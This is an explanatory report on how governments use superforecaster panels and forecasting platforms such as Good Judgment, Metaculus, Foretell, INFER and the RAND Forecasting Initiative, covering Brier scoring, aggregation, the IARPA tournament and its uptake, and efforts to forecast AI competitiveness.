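# Government use of superforecaster panels and forecasting platforms on AI questions

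## How forecasting panels work and how they are scored

A forecasting panel is a group of people who give numerical probabilities for future events. Governments have long taken judgements about how likely events are from analysts and advisers, but mostly in words. Numerical forecasts became more common after the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, paid for a tournament on geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2015. AI is an obvious subject for forecasting panels because officials have to plan for it and there is little historical data to extrapolate from.

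Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania professor whose team won that tournament, explained the preference for numbers at a conference hosted by Harvard Kennedy School (2026). He said experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance, so nobody can check their forecasts afterwards. He added that a well-known expert who does give a number can at best tie with the competition and may lose status. *Asking Better Questions*, a short paper on forecasting AI (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023), gives much the same explanation for why policymakers have been slow to adopt the practice.

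### Who makes the forecasts

A government that wants probabilities can turn to superforecasters, open platforms, expert panels or prediction markets.

Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts on scored questions placed them among the most accurate. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, coined the word. At the end of each tournament season, the project put its top 2% of forecasters into teams of their own for the next season (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*). *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the team's own account, reports that they maintained their accuracy two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. Many would be expected to slip back, because a one-season ranking rewards luck as well as skill. Good Judgment Inc, a company that grew out of the project, now advises public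 bodies and banks.

A forecasting platform is a website where many people give probabilities on the same questions and are scored once the answers are known. Anyone can join Metaculus, which has thousands of forecasters. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the US research organisation RAND, takes applications from anyone with an interest in technology or geopolitics. Platforms keep a record of every forecast, but their members mostly choose which questions to answer, so a dull question that matters to a ministry may attract few forecasters.

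An expert panel is a fixed group of specialists chosen for their knowledge of the subject. The best-known one on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel surveys AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month. The usual objection to such panels is that earlier research, as summarized by Atanasov and colleagues, found surprisingly little relationship between forecasting accuracy and education, professional experience or eminence. Much of that research concerned politics, though, and may not apply to a technical field.

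In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 on a "yes" trades at $0.30, the implied probability is about 30%. Markets need traders, which is a problem for a government that wants to run one among a few hundred officials. The usual solution is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it as people buy. In the Good Judgment Project's version, buying 100 "yes" shares in a new market raised the price of a $100 contract from $50.00 to $59.87. Atanasov and colleagues found that markets with this program forecast more accurately than markets in which traders dealt only with one another, especially on questions with little trading.

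*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a test in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to either a prediction market or a poll, where each person states a probability. Over 261 events, the market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. Team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers had weighted the forecasts by past performance and adjusted the result statistically. Atanasov and colleagues later compared superforecasters with everyone else on the 136 questions of the tournament's final season. The superforecasters' combined forecasts were about 21% more accurate, although the other groups were more than three times as large, and the choice between market and poll made no significant difference. Superforecasters mostly ended up in a market or a poll by their own choice or because of where they had played before, so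 the comparison between formats is less reliable than the comparison between superforecasters and everyone else.

### Writing a question that someone can score

Forecasters cannot help with a question that has no definite answer. "Will AI transform the economy?" has no date, nobody is responsible for announcing the result, and "transform" means different things to a labour economist and an investor in data centres. Two forecasters could answer 90% and 10% while expecting the same future.

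A usable substitute might be "Will output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector grow by more than 3% in calendar year 2029, according to the first annual figure that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes?" This wording gives a date, a threshold and a named source. Its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how the question is answered, also specify the first published figure. Statisticians revise productivity figures, so without the word "first" the answer could change from yes to no a year after forecasters were scored. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of GJ Open, a public platform that Good Judgment runs, sets a default rule that the first release counts and later revisions do not.

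Making the question this precise has removed AI from it. Productivity could rise because of cheap energy, or AI could upend several professions while overall productivity barely changed. The usual solution is issue decomposition, which means breaking a broad policy question into smaller ones that people can forecast and score. Besides productivity, these might cover the share of firms that report using AI in an official survey, employment in a few named occupations, and spending on data centres. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the platform's operators take requests from RAND's researchers and the policymakers those researchers support, work out what the person wants to know, and split it into smaller questions. Someone still has to judge how the answers add up to "transform", and no scoring rule tests that judgement.

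GJ Open's staff acknowledge that the event that matters can often happen in many ways, so a narrowly defined question that covers only one or two of them may resolve "no" even though the event happens. The staff therefore run a mix of strict and loose questions.

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, but the criteria do not always settle a question. The site's administrators resolve a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annul it when the facts are clear but the wording did not provide for them. Forecasters receive no score in either case. One Metaculus question concerned whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026, but the company had already done so before the question opened, without the question's author knowing. For a few highly important questions, Metaculus names a person or group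 in advance to rule on the outcome. This is one way to handle a vague word like "transform", but forecasters must then guess what the judge will think.

The same methods apply to conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event assuming that something else happens, such as the adoption of a policy. If the condition is not met, the question is void. Scenarios describe possible futures, usually without probabilities, and cannot be scored.

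### The Brier score and calibration

Once the outcome is known, the standard measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, originally proposed for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

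An older version of the Brier score causes a good deal of confusion. It adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes/no question. GJ Open uses this version, so a 70% forecast that comes true scores 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 2. Some papers, such as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), use the sum and then halve it "by convention". A score of 0.20 is mediocre on the 0-to-1 scale but good on the 0-to-2 scale.

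The Brier score squares the forecast's error so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. If the score were simply the probability given to whatever happened, they would gain by exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six: an honest forecaster says 17% and earns 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% earns 0.80. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, but she expects 0.25 if she says either 90% or 50%. Statisticians call a rule with this feature "proper". Metaculus uses a different proper rule, based on logarithms, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

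A forecaster's score on one question is almost no evidence of skill, since a good forecaster can say 70% and be unlucky. If each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21 per question, and one who always says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, where lower is better. Chance can easily hide a gap that small. The better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions, and few panels have had nearly that many AI questions resolve.

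Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration is necessary but easy to achieve. If 30 of 100 events occur, a forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21, but does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A second forecaster puts 60 events at 10%, of which 6 happen, and 40 events at 60%, of which 24 happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are more useful because they separate likely events from unlikely ones, which gives her a better Brier score of 0.15.

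This second skill is discrimination, which Tetlock calls "resolution" (unrelated to resolving a question). It accounts for nearly all of the superforecasters' lead. In the final season of the tournament, Atanasov and colleagues measured nearly equal calibration errors, 0.009 for the superforecaster polls and 0.008 for the ordinary ones. On discrimination, where higher is better, the superforecaster polls scored 0.44 and the ordinary polls 0.37. An organisation that advertises its forecasts as well calibrated is therefore claiming only the easier of the two skills.

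### From many forecasts to one

A panel produces a spread of opinions, but officials generally want one number, the aggregate forecast. That number depends on the method used to combine the opinions. If three people give 10%, 20% and 40%, the mean is 23.3% and the median, the middle value, is 20%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability into odds (0.11, 0.25 and 0.67 to one), multiplies them, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability, which gives 20.9%.

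| Method | Aggregate | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 23.3% | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Median | 20.0% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 20.9% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Mean, extremized with a = 1.5 | 14.4% | 0.73 | 0.02 |

These figures are close together because the three people roughly agree. Forecasters often disagree much more about AI, particularly about catastrophes. If the three forecasts were 0.1%, 1% and 30%, the mean would be 10.4%, the geometric mean of odds 1.6% and the median 1%. A minister could therefore be told that the risk is about one in ten or one in a hundred, depending on how the same three forecasts were combined.

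Platforms differ in how they combine forecasts into the figure they display. The Metaculus community figure is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. GJ Open shows the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts, and before August 2022 it showed their median. The RAND platform starts with a plain mean and later gives more weight to people with good records.

Weighting by track record is the simplest improvement. If the person who said 10% has the best record and counts three times as much as each of the others, the average falls from 23.3% to 18%. The Good Judgment Project used much larger differences in weight. Its most accurate superforecaster counted 13 times as much as the median superforecaster, and the most accurate forecaster in the ordinary teams counted 16 times as much as the median one there. Weighting can help because forecasting skill persists, so past scores help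 predict future ones, but it helps less than picking good forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues found that a plain average of superforecasters beat the fully weighted and adjusted forecast of the larger crowd, with Brier scores 15% lower. On Metaculus questions that resolved in 2021, an elaborate weighted aggregate scored 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary community forecast. Metaculus has since retired the weighted aggregate.

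Extremizing means pushing the aggregate away from 50%, towards 0 or 1. The usual formula takes the average p and returns pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a is a number above 1. With a = 1.5, the ordinary teams' setting in the tournament's last season, 23.3% becomes 14.4%, and 70% becomes 78%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) argues that extremizing corrects two distortions. The first comes from the limits of the probability scale. If the right answer is 99%, a careless forecaster can err upwards by one point at most but downwards by dozens, so errors pull the mean, though not the median, towards 50%. The second affects the median too. Each forecaster knows that she lacks some of the facts and sensibly shades her number towards 50%. If ten people say 60% for ten different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons would be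 far more confident than 60%.

That last argument depends on the forecasters having different reasons. If ten people have all read the same three reports, extremizing their average only adds false confidence. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* also argues that the average should be pushed away from the base rate (how often such events usually happen), not away from 50%. The method in that paper made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. The Good Judgment Project chose its value of a using hundreds of questions that had already resolved. No such questions exist for AI in 2040, so a sponsor who extremizes a forecast about it has to use a value chosen for other questions.

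### When the answer comes too late

Trust in nearly every long-range forecast about AI also rests on the forecaster's record on short questions about other subjects. The median question in the IARPA tournament stayed open for 82 days, and half of the questions lasted between 40 and 153 days. The questions that governments most want answered about AI concern 2030, 2040 or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Nobody can score forecasts on these questions until years after the policies they were meant to inform, which is too late to help decide whether to believe them.

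Superforecasters' skill may carry over to long-range questions about AI. They kept their edge across a wide range of topics, and careful habits such as updating on new evidence ought to help over any time span. But the evidence covers only questions of up to about a year. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that polls had their biggest advantage over markets at the start of "long-duration" questions, though each season of the tournament lasted only about nine months. Skill at judging whether a ceasefire will hold until March may have little to do with judging a technology that could speed up its own development. Forecasters also learn from feedback, which they don't get on a twenty-year question.

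Long-range questions also weaken incentives, because a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the score eventually arrives and the forecaster still cares about it. *About FRI* lists "methods to incentivize truthful long-run forecasts" among the Forecasting Research Institute's research aims, which suggests that the problem is still open. One workaround is to have forecasters predict what a panel of experts will say at some later date. This produces a definite answer, but the answer is an opinion. Another is to score the same people on AI questions that resolve within a year or two. That is probably the best check available, though it tests knowledge of the near future and gives only weak evidence of skill at longer range. Metaculus staff warn that questions also get harder to write the further ahead they reach, since the criteria must cover outcomes that nobody has imagined yet.

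### Four levels of uptake

An accurate forecast may never reach anyone who could act on it. Four levels of uptake describe how far a forecast got inside a government, and each requires different evidence.

The lowest level is that a public body commissioned or requested the forecast. A contract, tender or grant record is enough to establish this. The RAND Forecasting Initiative says it receives requests from policymakers, but this is weaker evidence because the statement doesn't identify the policymakers or their questions.

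The next step is delivery to officials, which a dated briefing or a report addressed to a department would establish. The operator of the RAND platform tells its forecasters that government stakeholders receive frequent reports containing their written reasoning. This is good evidence that reports went out, though it rests on the operator's own account and doesn't show whether anybody read them.

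Citation in an official document is the easiest of the three to check, since anyone can look up the passage. It can happen without the other two, as when a civil servant quotes a Metaculus figure that no department asked for in a footnote that affects no decision.

At the highest level, someone credits the forecast with affecting a decision. This requires a statement from an official, or an official record, linking a particular decision to the forecast, preferably with an account of what would have happened otherwise. The same claim from the organisation that sold the forecast is weaker evidence. Even a sincere official may be wrong, because most decisions have many causes and people tidy up their reasons afterwards. A forecast may also affect a decision without being credited. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, said on the same panel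 as Tetlock that she wants prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with human judgement and responsibility after that. An official who works like that might rely on a forecast and never mention it in writing.

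## The IARPA tournament and what US intelligence did with its results

Researchers learned much of what they know about choosing and combining forecasters from one programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which IARPA funded until 2015. IARPA wanted more accurate forecasts of world events but had no good record of how accurate existing ones were. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that US intelligence agencies do not systematically check their estimates against what happened, and that many officials and scholars consider such checks impossible or unwise. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman write in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that, in their experience, many people in the agencies preferred critical review of an analysis to scientific measurement of its accuracy.

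### How the tournament worked

IARPA picked five teams from universities and industry and let each develop its own forecasting method. It posed about 100 to 150 questions a year, according to the University of Pennsylvania political scientist Horowitz in *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3*. Typical questions were whether a particular president would leave office before a given date, or whether two countries would go to war within six months.

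Teams could revise their forecasts every day. The scorers averaged each team's daily Brier scores over the days a question was open, then averaged the results across questions. This rewarded teams that were right early. Suppose two teams both start at 60% on a question that stays open for 50 days and resolves "yes". If one moves to 90% after 10 days and the other after 40, their scores are 0.04 and 0.13.

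Daily averaging meant that forecasters could gain by overstating the chance of any event that would close the question early, as *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the consultancy Arb Research, notes in a footnote (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). Suppose, for example, that a question runs for two days, and that the event has a 20% chance of happening on the first day and no chance afterwards. If it happens, the first day's forecast determines the whole score. If it does not, that forecast determines only half of the score, and the forecaster can safely say 0% on the second day. Her best first-day forecast is therefore 33%, although she believes 20%. The distortion is smaller on longer questions where the event could happen at any time, but the tournament's scoring was not strictly "proper".

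IARPA measured the teams against a control group and set accuracy targets that rose each year. The fourth-year target was reportedly to beat the control group by 50%. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, met the final year's target by the end of the first year, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. IARPA eventually dropped the other four teams. Good Judgment's staff say the project led those teams by 35% to 72%.

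### What made the Good Judgment Project accurate

The Good Judgment Project's researchers had reason to doubt that anyone could forecast politics well. In Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, they recall a long-term study in which people often struggled to beat simple actuarial models, even in their own areas of expertise. They responded by recording each person's accuracy, training people and putting them in teams before combining their forecasts by algorithm. Eva Chen, who belonged to a losing team and later joined Good Judgment, told Popular Science that her old team had concentrated instead on elaborate algorithms for combining the crowd's answers.

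The training taught forecasters to recognise cognitive biases and to start from base rates. In a 2019 chapter, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues describe another improvement, giving forecasters a response scale with more gradations of uncertainty. Accuracy consistently fell when researchers rounded numerical forecasts to the few verbal categories that intelligence analysts use.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the project's own rounded figures for the gains from teaming and selection, apparently measured by Brier score. Teams of ordinary forecasters beat the combined forecast of the crowd by about 10%. Prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, though this lead disappeared when the researchers weighted and adjusted the teams' forecasts. Teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. If these gains multiply, a superforecaster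 team would score roughly 0.10 to 0.12 where the crowd scores 0.20, but the comparisons may not come from the same questions or seasons. The project also reported that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals. This is larger than the 10% lead over the crowd, probably because the crowd's combined forecast is more accurate than a typical individual's.

These figures do not fully separate the effects of selection and teamwork, because superforecasters worked in their own teams and part of their lead may come from having excellent teammates. Effort also matters. Warren Hatch, a Wall Street professional who volunteered for the project, noticed that the best members of his team had disappeared and worked out what they had been doing differently. He began to explain his forecasts in writing and revise them more often, and the project made him a superforecaster in its second year. Steven Rieber,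 who managed ACE for IARPA, said he had not expected the programme to find superforecasters.

### The 30% claim

The tournament is best known outside the field for the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. The claim first appeared in print on 1 November 2013, in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average analyst with access to intercepted communications and other secrets.

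Others dropped the caveats when they repeated the claim. In April 2014 The Washington Times (2014) repeated an NPR story that the top one percent of a group of average people had beaten those with classified information by 30%. *What I’ve Learned from the Good Judgment Project* (Campbell, 2015) quotes the NPR story, which relied on "one report". *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), an October 2021 white paper from Good Judgment Inc, called superforecasters "over 30% more accurate" than analysts who forecast the same events.

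People usually support the claim by citing a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues. They used 139 questions from the tournament's third season (autumn 2013 to early summer 2014) to compare the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts traded on the agencies' classified network. The project's best method scored about 0.15 and the analysts' market about 0.23, a difference of 34.7%. Ignatius cannot have taken his figure from the finished study, because fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when his column appeared. He may have seen results from the second season.

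The winning method, All Surveys Logit, combined the latest forecasts from people who had stated probabilities directly. It gave more weight to those with good records, relevant expertise and favourable psychological profiles, and then extremized the result. The forecasters included both superforecasters and thousands of ordinary volunteers, so the study did not test superforecasters on their own. A 2017 article by Mellers and others from the project wrongly credited superforecasters with the result, as a reader pointed out in a discussion with technicalities and colleagues. After Good Judgment Inc confirmed the point, the reviewers wrote that they knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market.

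Their main criticism, however, concerns the method of combining forecasts. In the same study, the project's other ways of turning its volunteers' opinions into one number did much less well:

| Good Judgment Project forecast | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
| --- | --- |
| Simple average of forecasters | Notably worse |
| The project's own prediction market | About the same |
| All Surveys Logit | 34.7% better |

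If volunteers and analysts did about equally well when trading in markets, much of the gap must come from the algorithm. Analysts might have closed some of it if someone had collected their probabilities directly and processed them the same way. The researchers also chose All Surveys Logit after seeing how about twenty methods had performed, which tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. Goldstein and his colleagues answered that several other methods came within 2% of it, which weakens this objection. The scoring rule may also have helped the project slightly, since the project rewarded its poll forecasters under that rule while the two markets used another.

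A co-author of *Keeping Score*, a white paper on geopolitical forecasting from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, raised a separate problem in reply to the review. Intelligence analysts specialise, but the market let anyone trade on any question. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have guessed the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. Nobody outside the agencies knows how often this happened, so the result is weak evidence of how forecasters compare with experts working in their own fields.

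Two Good Judgment executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, have since accepted part of the criticism, admitting that "imprecise language" on the company's website had added to the confusion. They offered an indirect comparison instead. In the tournament's fourth season, superforecasters traded in their own market, and their prices were about as accurate as All Surveys Logit on the same questions. All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% a year earlier, so the superforecasters would probably have beaten it too. According to AI Impacts, Tetlock has made a similar argument, saying that the project beat the analysts' market by 25% or 30%, about the same margin by which superforecasters beat the project's own public market.

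This reasoning is plausible, but it applies one season's results to another, and "no significant difference" does not mean that two methods are equally accurate. The documented result is narrower than the famous claim, though still striking given how much the sponsor spends on secret information. In one season, a carefully weighted poll of volunteers without classified access was about a third more accurate than a market of analysts who had it.

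### The market inside the agencies

IARPA and the Director of National Intelligence's office for analytic standards started the analysts' market in 2010 as an experiment, and it outlasted the tournament. Participants traded points instead of money to avoid possible conflicts of interest. By the end, about 4,300 people had made an estimated 190,000 forecasts (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

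The best evidence that the market improved on ordinary intelligence work comes from Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted the same questions on the market. Because the reports expressed likelihood in words, experienced analysts who had not traded on those questions translated the wording into probabilities. The market's forecasts were more accurate than the translated ones.

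In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, Mandel (2019) questioned this comparison. The people who used the market had volunteered and may have been unusually good with numbers, while analysts who write reports are under much greater pressure to account for what they say. Mandel also found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of the translators' own forecasts and the accuracy of their readings of the reports. Their own opinions may have influenced those readings, in which case the study partly measured how good the translators were at forecasting. Stastny and Lehner published a reply, but the problem is hard to avoid as long as reports contain no numerical probabilities.

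The market's record had little effect on intelligence reporting. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that analysts cited the market in 10 to 20 finished reports over its life, or about two a year. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training module to their analysts, but none of the 25 interviewees knew of any attempt to use forecasts from the tournament's polls in a finished report. On the scale of uptake, US intelligence commissioned both the market and the polls, and occasionally cited the market. Nobody appears to have publicly credited either with affecting a decision.

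The immediate reason the market closed was that no office wanted to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running an established system fell outside their mandate to develop new methods. Funding ran out in 2020, and by 2021 the intelligence agencies had no known forecasting tournament or market of their own. A public platform, later called INFER, continued some of the work outside the agencies.

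The white paper *Keeping Score* offers a more technical explanation. It argues that prediction markets suit classified networks badly because few people have the clearance to trade, and a market with few traders gives poor prices. Automated market makers can help, but someone has to set and adjust them. *Keeping Score* also warns of the secrecy heuristic, people's tendency to treat information as more reliable because it is secret. Cleared analysts may share this bias, which could in some cases make their combined forecast worse than one from people who read only the news.

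Bureaucratic explanations have more support among the people involved. Of the 25 officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed, 60% gave answers that touched on bureaucratic politics, 56% on a lack of interest in probabilities, and 48% on doubts or ignorance about whether the platforms worked. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use or a lack of transparency. These percentages are rough, because the researchers based them on a question about how to help future projects survive, and counted an answer towards an explanation if any one of the three authors thought it fitted. They also found many interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so the sample probably includes few people who thought the forecasts were useless.

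Rieber described a limitation that better administration would not have removed. Forecasts cannot establish whether a country has a nuclear weapons programme today, how a dictator died or why two countries might go to war, and intelligence analysts spend much of their time on such questions. What officials want to know about the future is also often too vague to score. His example was an official US threat assessment that predicted growing "friction" as China increased its military activity around Taiwan. Policymakers find this meaningful, but someone would have to define "friction" before a forecaster could predict it.

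Perry World House's *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* reports that the National Intelligence Council announced a new pilot of a crowd-forecasting platform after earlier attempts "foundered for bureaucratic reasons".

### A company and a programme for machines

Good Judgment Inc, the project's commercial successor, sells consulting, training and access to superforecasters. Its clients include the US State Department's Foreign Service Institute, according to Dardaman and Gupta, who cite the company's website. The intelligence agencies had paid to develop the method but then left it unused.

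The company has tried to show that the superforecasters' advantage lasted after 2015. Karvetski compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 GJ Open users on 108 questions between 2015 and 2021. On days when both groups made forecasts, the superforecasters' combined forecast scored 0.146 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. This was 25% lower than the GJ Open users' 0.195. The questions stayed open for an average of 214 days, far longer than most tournament questions, and superforecasters were still more accurate 300 days before the answer was known than GJ Open users were 30 days before.

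The white paper is marketing as well as research, and its comparison was undemanding. The average GJ Open user answered fewer than three of the 108 questions, while the average superforecaster answered 25 and made almost eleven forecasts on each. Karvetski shows that selected, diligent forecasters do much better than casual ones, but the study did not include subject experts.

Konstantinos Nikolopoulos, a researcher at Durham University, made the more practical objection that superforecasters are few, take years to find, and have their time controlled by whoever has access to them. He and his colleagues ran a smaller contest with 314 people over nine months and found two superforecasters. He concluded that any organisation could hold a competition among its own staff and rely on the winners. An intelligence agency could do this without sharing its questions with a contractor.

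IARPA, meanwhile, turned to combining analysts with software. By 2023 Rieber was working on REASON (Rapid Explanation Analysis Sourcing Online), a programme intended to use AI to give analysts instant suggestions as they work. In ACE, human teammates did this by questioning one another's reasoning. REASON is meant to improve analysts' reasoning, and better forecasts would be one result.

### How much of the record concerns AI

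The tournament's results are now a standard argument for forecasting AI. Dardaman and Gupta, for example, cite the project's victory, "even against the intelligence agency's analysts", in recommending that technology designers and policymakers use forecasts of AI progress. There appears to be no published count of how many of the tournament's questions concerned AI or any other technology. At 100 to 150 questions a year, the four seasons would have included 400 to 600 questions. The project's data are on Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so someone could make the count.

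Probably few, if any, of the questions were about AI. IARPA designed the tournament around geopolitical events, and participants remember questions about North Korean politics and Venezuelan gas subsidies. The company's later set of 108 questions covered elections, economics, Covid-19 and other geopolitical events. Hatch says that superforecasters add little when important information is not public, such as when governments base decisions on classified data. AI forecasts often face the same difficulty, because outsiders do not know how companies' unreleased models perform.

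The tournament therefore did not show whether general forecasting skill beats expertise in machine learning. technicalities and colleagues suspect, with only 40% confidence, that expertise matters more in machine learning than in politics, because a forecaster has to understand why models improve with scale before judging how far they will go. They suggest recruiting machine learning researchers who enjoy forecasting and picking the best by their scores. In other fields, they found just one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. Hatch replied that most of the research they reviewed had not included superforecasters, and that the best results come from using forecasters and experts together.

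## Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

Funding for the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market ran out in 2020. In June of that year, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched Foretell, a public forecasting platform on technology and security. The University of Maryland took it over in 2022 and renamed it INFER, and RAND turned it into the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024. RAND has since shut it down. According to its online archive, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on the platform over its lifetime.

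### Who paid and who was supposed to read the forecasts

CSET ran Foretell as a pilot project. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) gives Foretell's guiding question as what the technology and security landscape would look like in 2025. More than 2,000 people had taken part by 31 January 2022, when Adam Russell announced Foretell's move to the University of Maryland. Russell was chief scientist of the university's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), which the US government funds. In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (2022), he promised that government policymakers would define the questions and that the results would directly support policy guidance and resource decisions.

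The funding came from a private foundation, Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $7,993,780 over two years for ARLIS to develop two forecasting platforms for policymakers. One was the public INFER site. INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022) promised an internal site for the whole US government the following year, but the programme's review of 2023 does not mention one. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) announced the change of owner, it described expansion to classified government sites only as a goal. Officials may therefore never have had an internal platform.

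INFER said its intended readers were officials in the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the State Department. The State Department's Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations met some of the best forecasters in 2022. That year INFER began sending quarterly reports, and alerts when the crowd's forecast on a question moved sharply. Two of the four alerts INFER highlighted at the end of 2022 were about computer chips, one on factory plans in Europe and one on an expected fall in Chinese production.

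RAND changed the platform's audience somewhat after the September 2024 relaunch. RAND staff joined as forecasters, and RAND research teams, whose clients were government officials, became important users. Forecasts now had to go through the researchers' studies before they reached officials.

### Breaking down competitiveness in AI

Questions such as "Will the United States keep its lead in AI?" are too vague to score, so Foretell's staff approached them through scenarios. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) described three ways technology and security might develop over five years. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) summarized them as different futures for the AI industry and for US-China technological tension. The team linked the scenarios to metrics, meaning statistics with a historical record that forecasters could predict.

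Foretell's staff were especially interested in cases where the crowd expected a metric to depart from its past trend. If a figure has grown by 10% a year, a forecast of another 10% adds little to extrapolating the trend, but a forecast of a fall is a reason to take that scenario more seriously. CSET looked at the first 16 metric questions to resolve and concluded only that crowd forecasting "might be" an effective way to spot such departures.

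One metric was the value of China's imports of chip-making equipment. The Trump administration had restricted exports to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and was considering further limits, so a collapse in imports was possible. The crowd's final forecast gave a 7% chance that imports would total less than $20 billion, and they totaled more. Foretell's staff later grouped this metric with US exports of chip-making equipment to China, US exports of chips to China, and Chinese imports of chips. Together, the four metrics are more informative than any one alone. For example, if China's total equipment imports rise while American equipment exports to China fall, Chinese factories are buying elsewhere, and American controls are hurting American firms more than Chinese ones.

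Trade statistics arrive late. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2021) asked for the 2022 figure. The question opened in April 2021 and drew 561 forecasts from 63 people, but nobody could resolve it until 28 August 2023. By then, the United States had already announced its big package of chip export controls, in autumn 2022.

CSET also tried using the crowd to settle disagreements among experts about the future of the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley. *Just Released CSET Paper* (Page, 2022) describes the crowd as an arbiter. Staff broke the question into measurable parts and asked the crowd to forecast them. Forecasts can help when experts disagree because they expect different facts, but they can't settle a disagreement about what the same facts would mean for the relationship.

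INFER developed the approach into its own form of issue decomposition. Its staff met with officials, identified the factors that would drive an outcome ten or more years away, and wrote short-term questions that could serve as early signs of it. Tolchard's *How INFER enhances the connection between hard science and policy* (2023) lists academic research, human capital and technological innovation among the factors in American competitiveness in AI. Titles on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Blog* show that the crowd's topics in the summer of 2022 included AI publications, which bear on research; the spread of AI skills, which bears on human capital; and AI patents in the United States and China, which bear on innovation.

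An official then has to interpret these forecasts together, which is difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crowd gives the United States a 70% chance of improving on each of its measures of research, human capital and innovation. If the three were independent, the chance that all of them improve would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, and the chance that at least two improve would be 78%. But they are not independent, since a cut in visas for foreign researchers, for example, would damage all three. If they always rose and fell together, the chance of all three improving would be 70%. The overall conclusion therefore depends on how the measures are related, which nobody asked the crowd to forecast.

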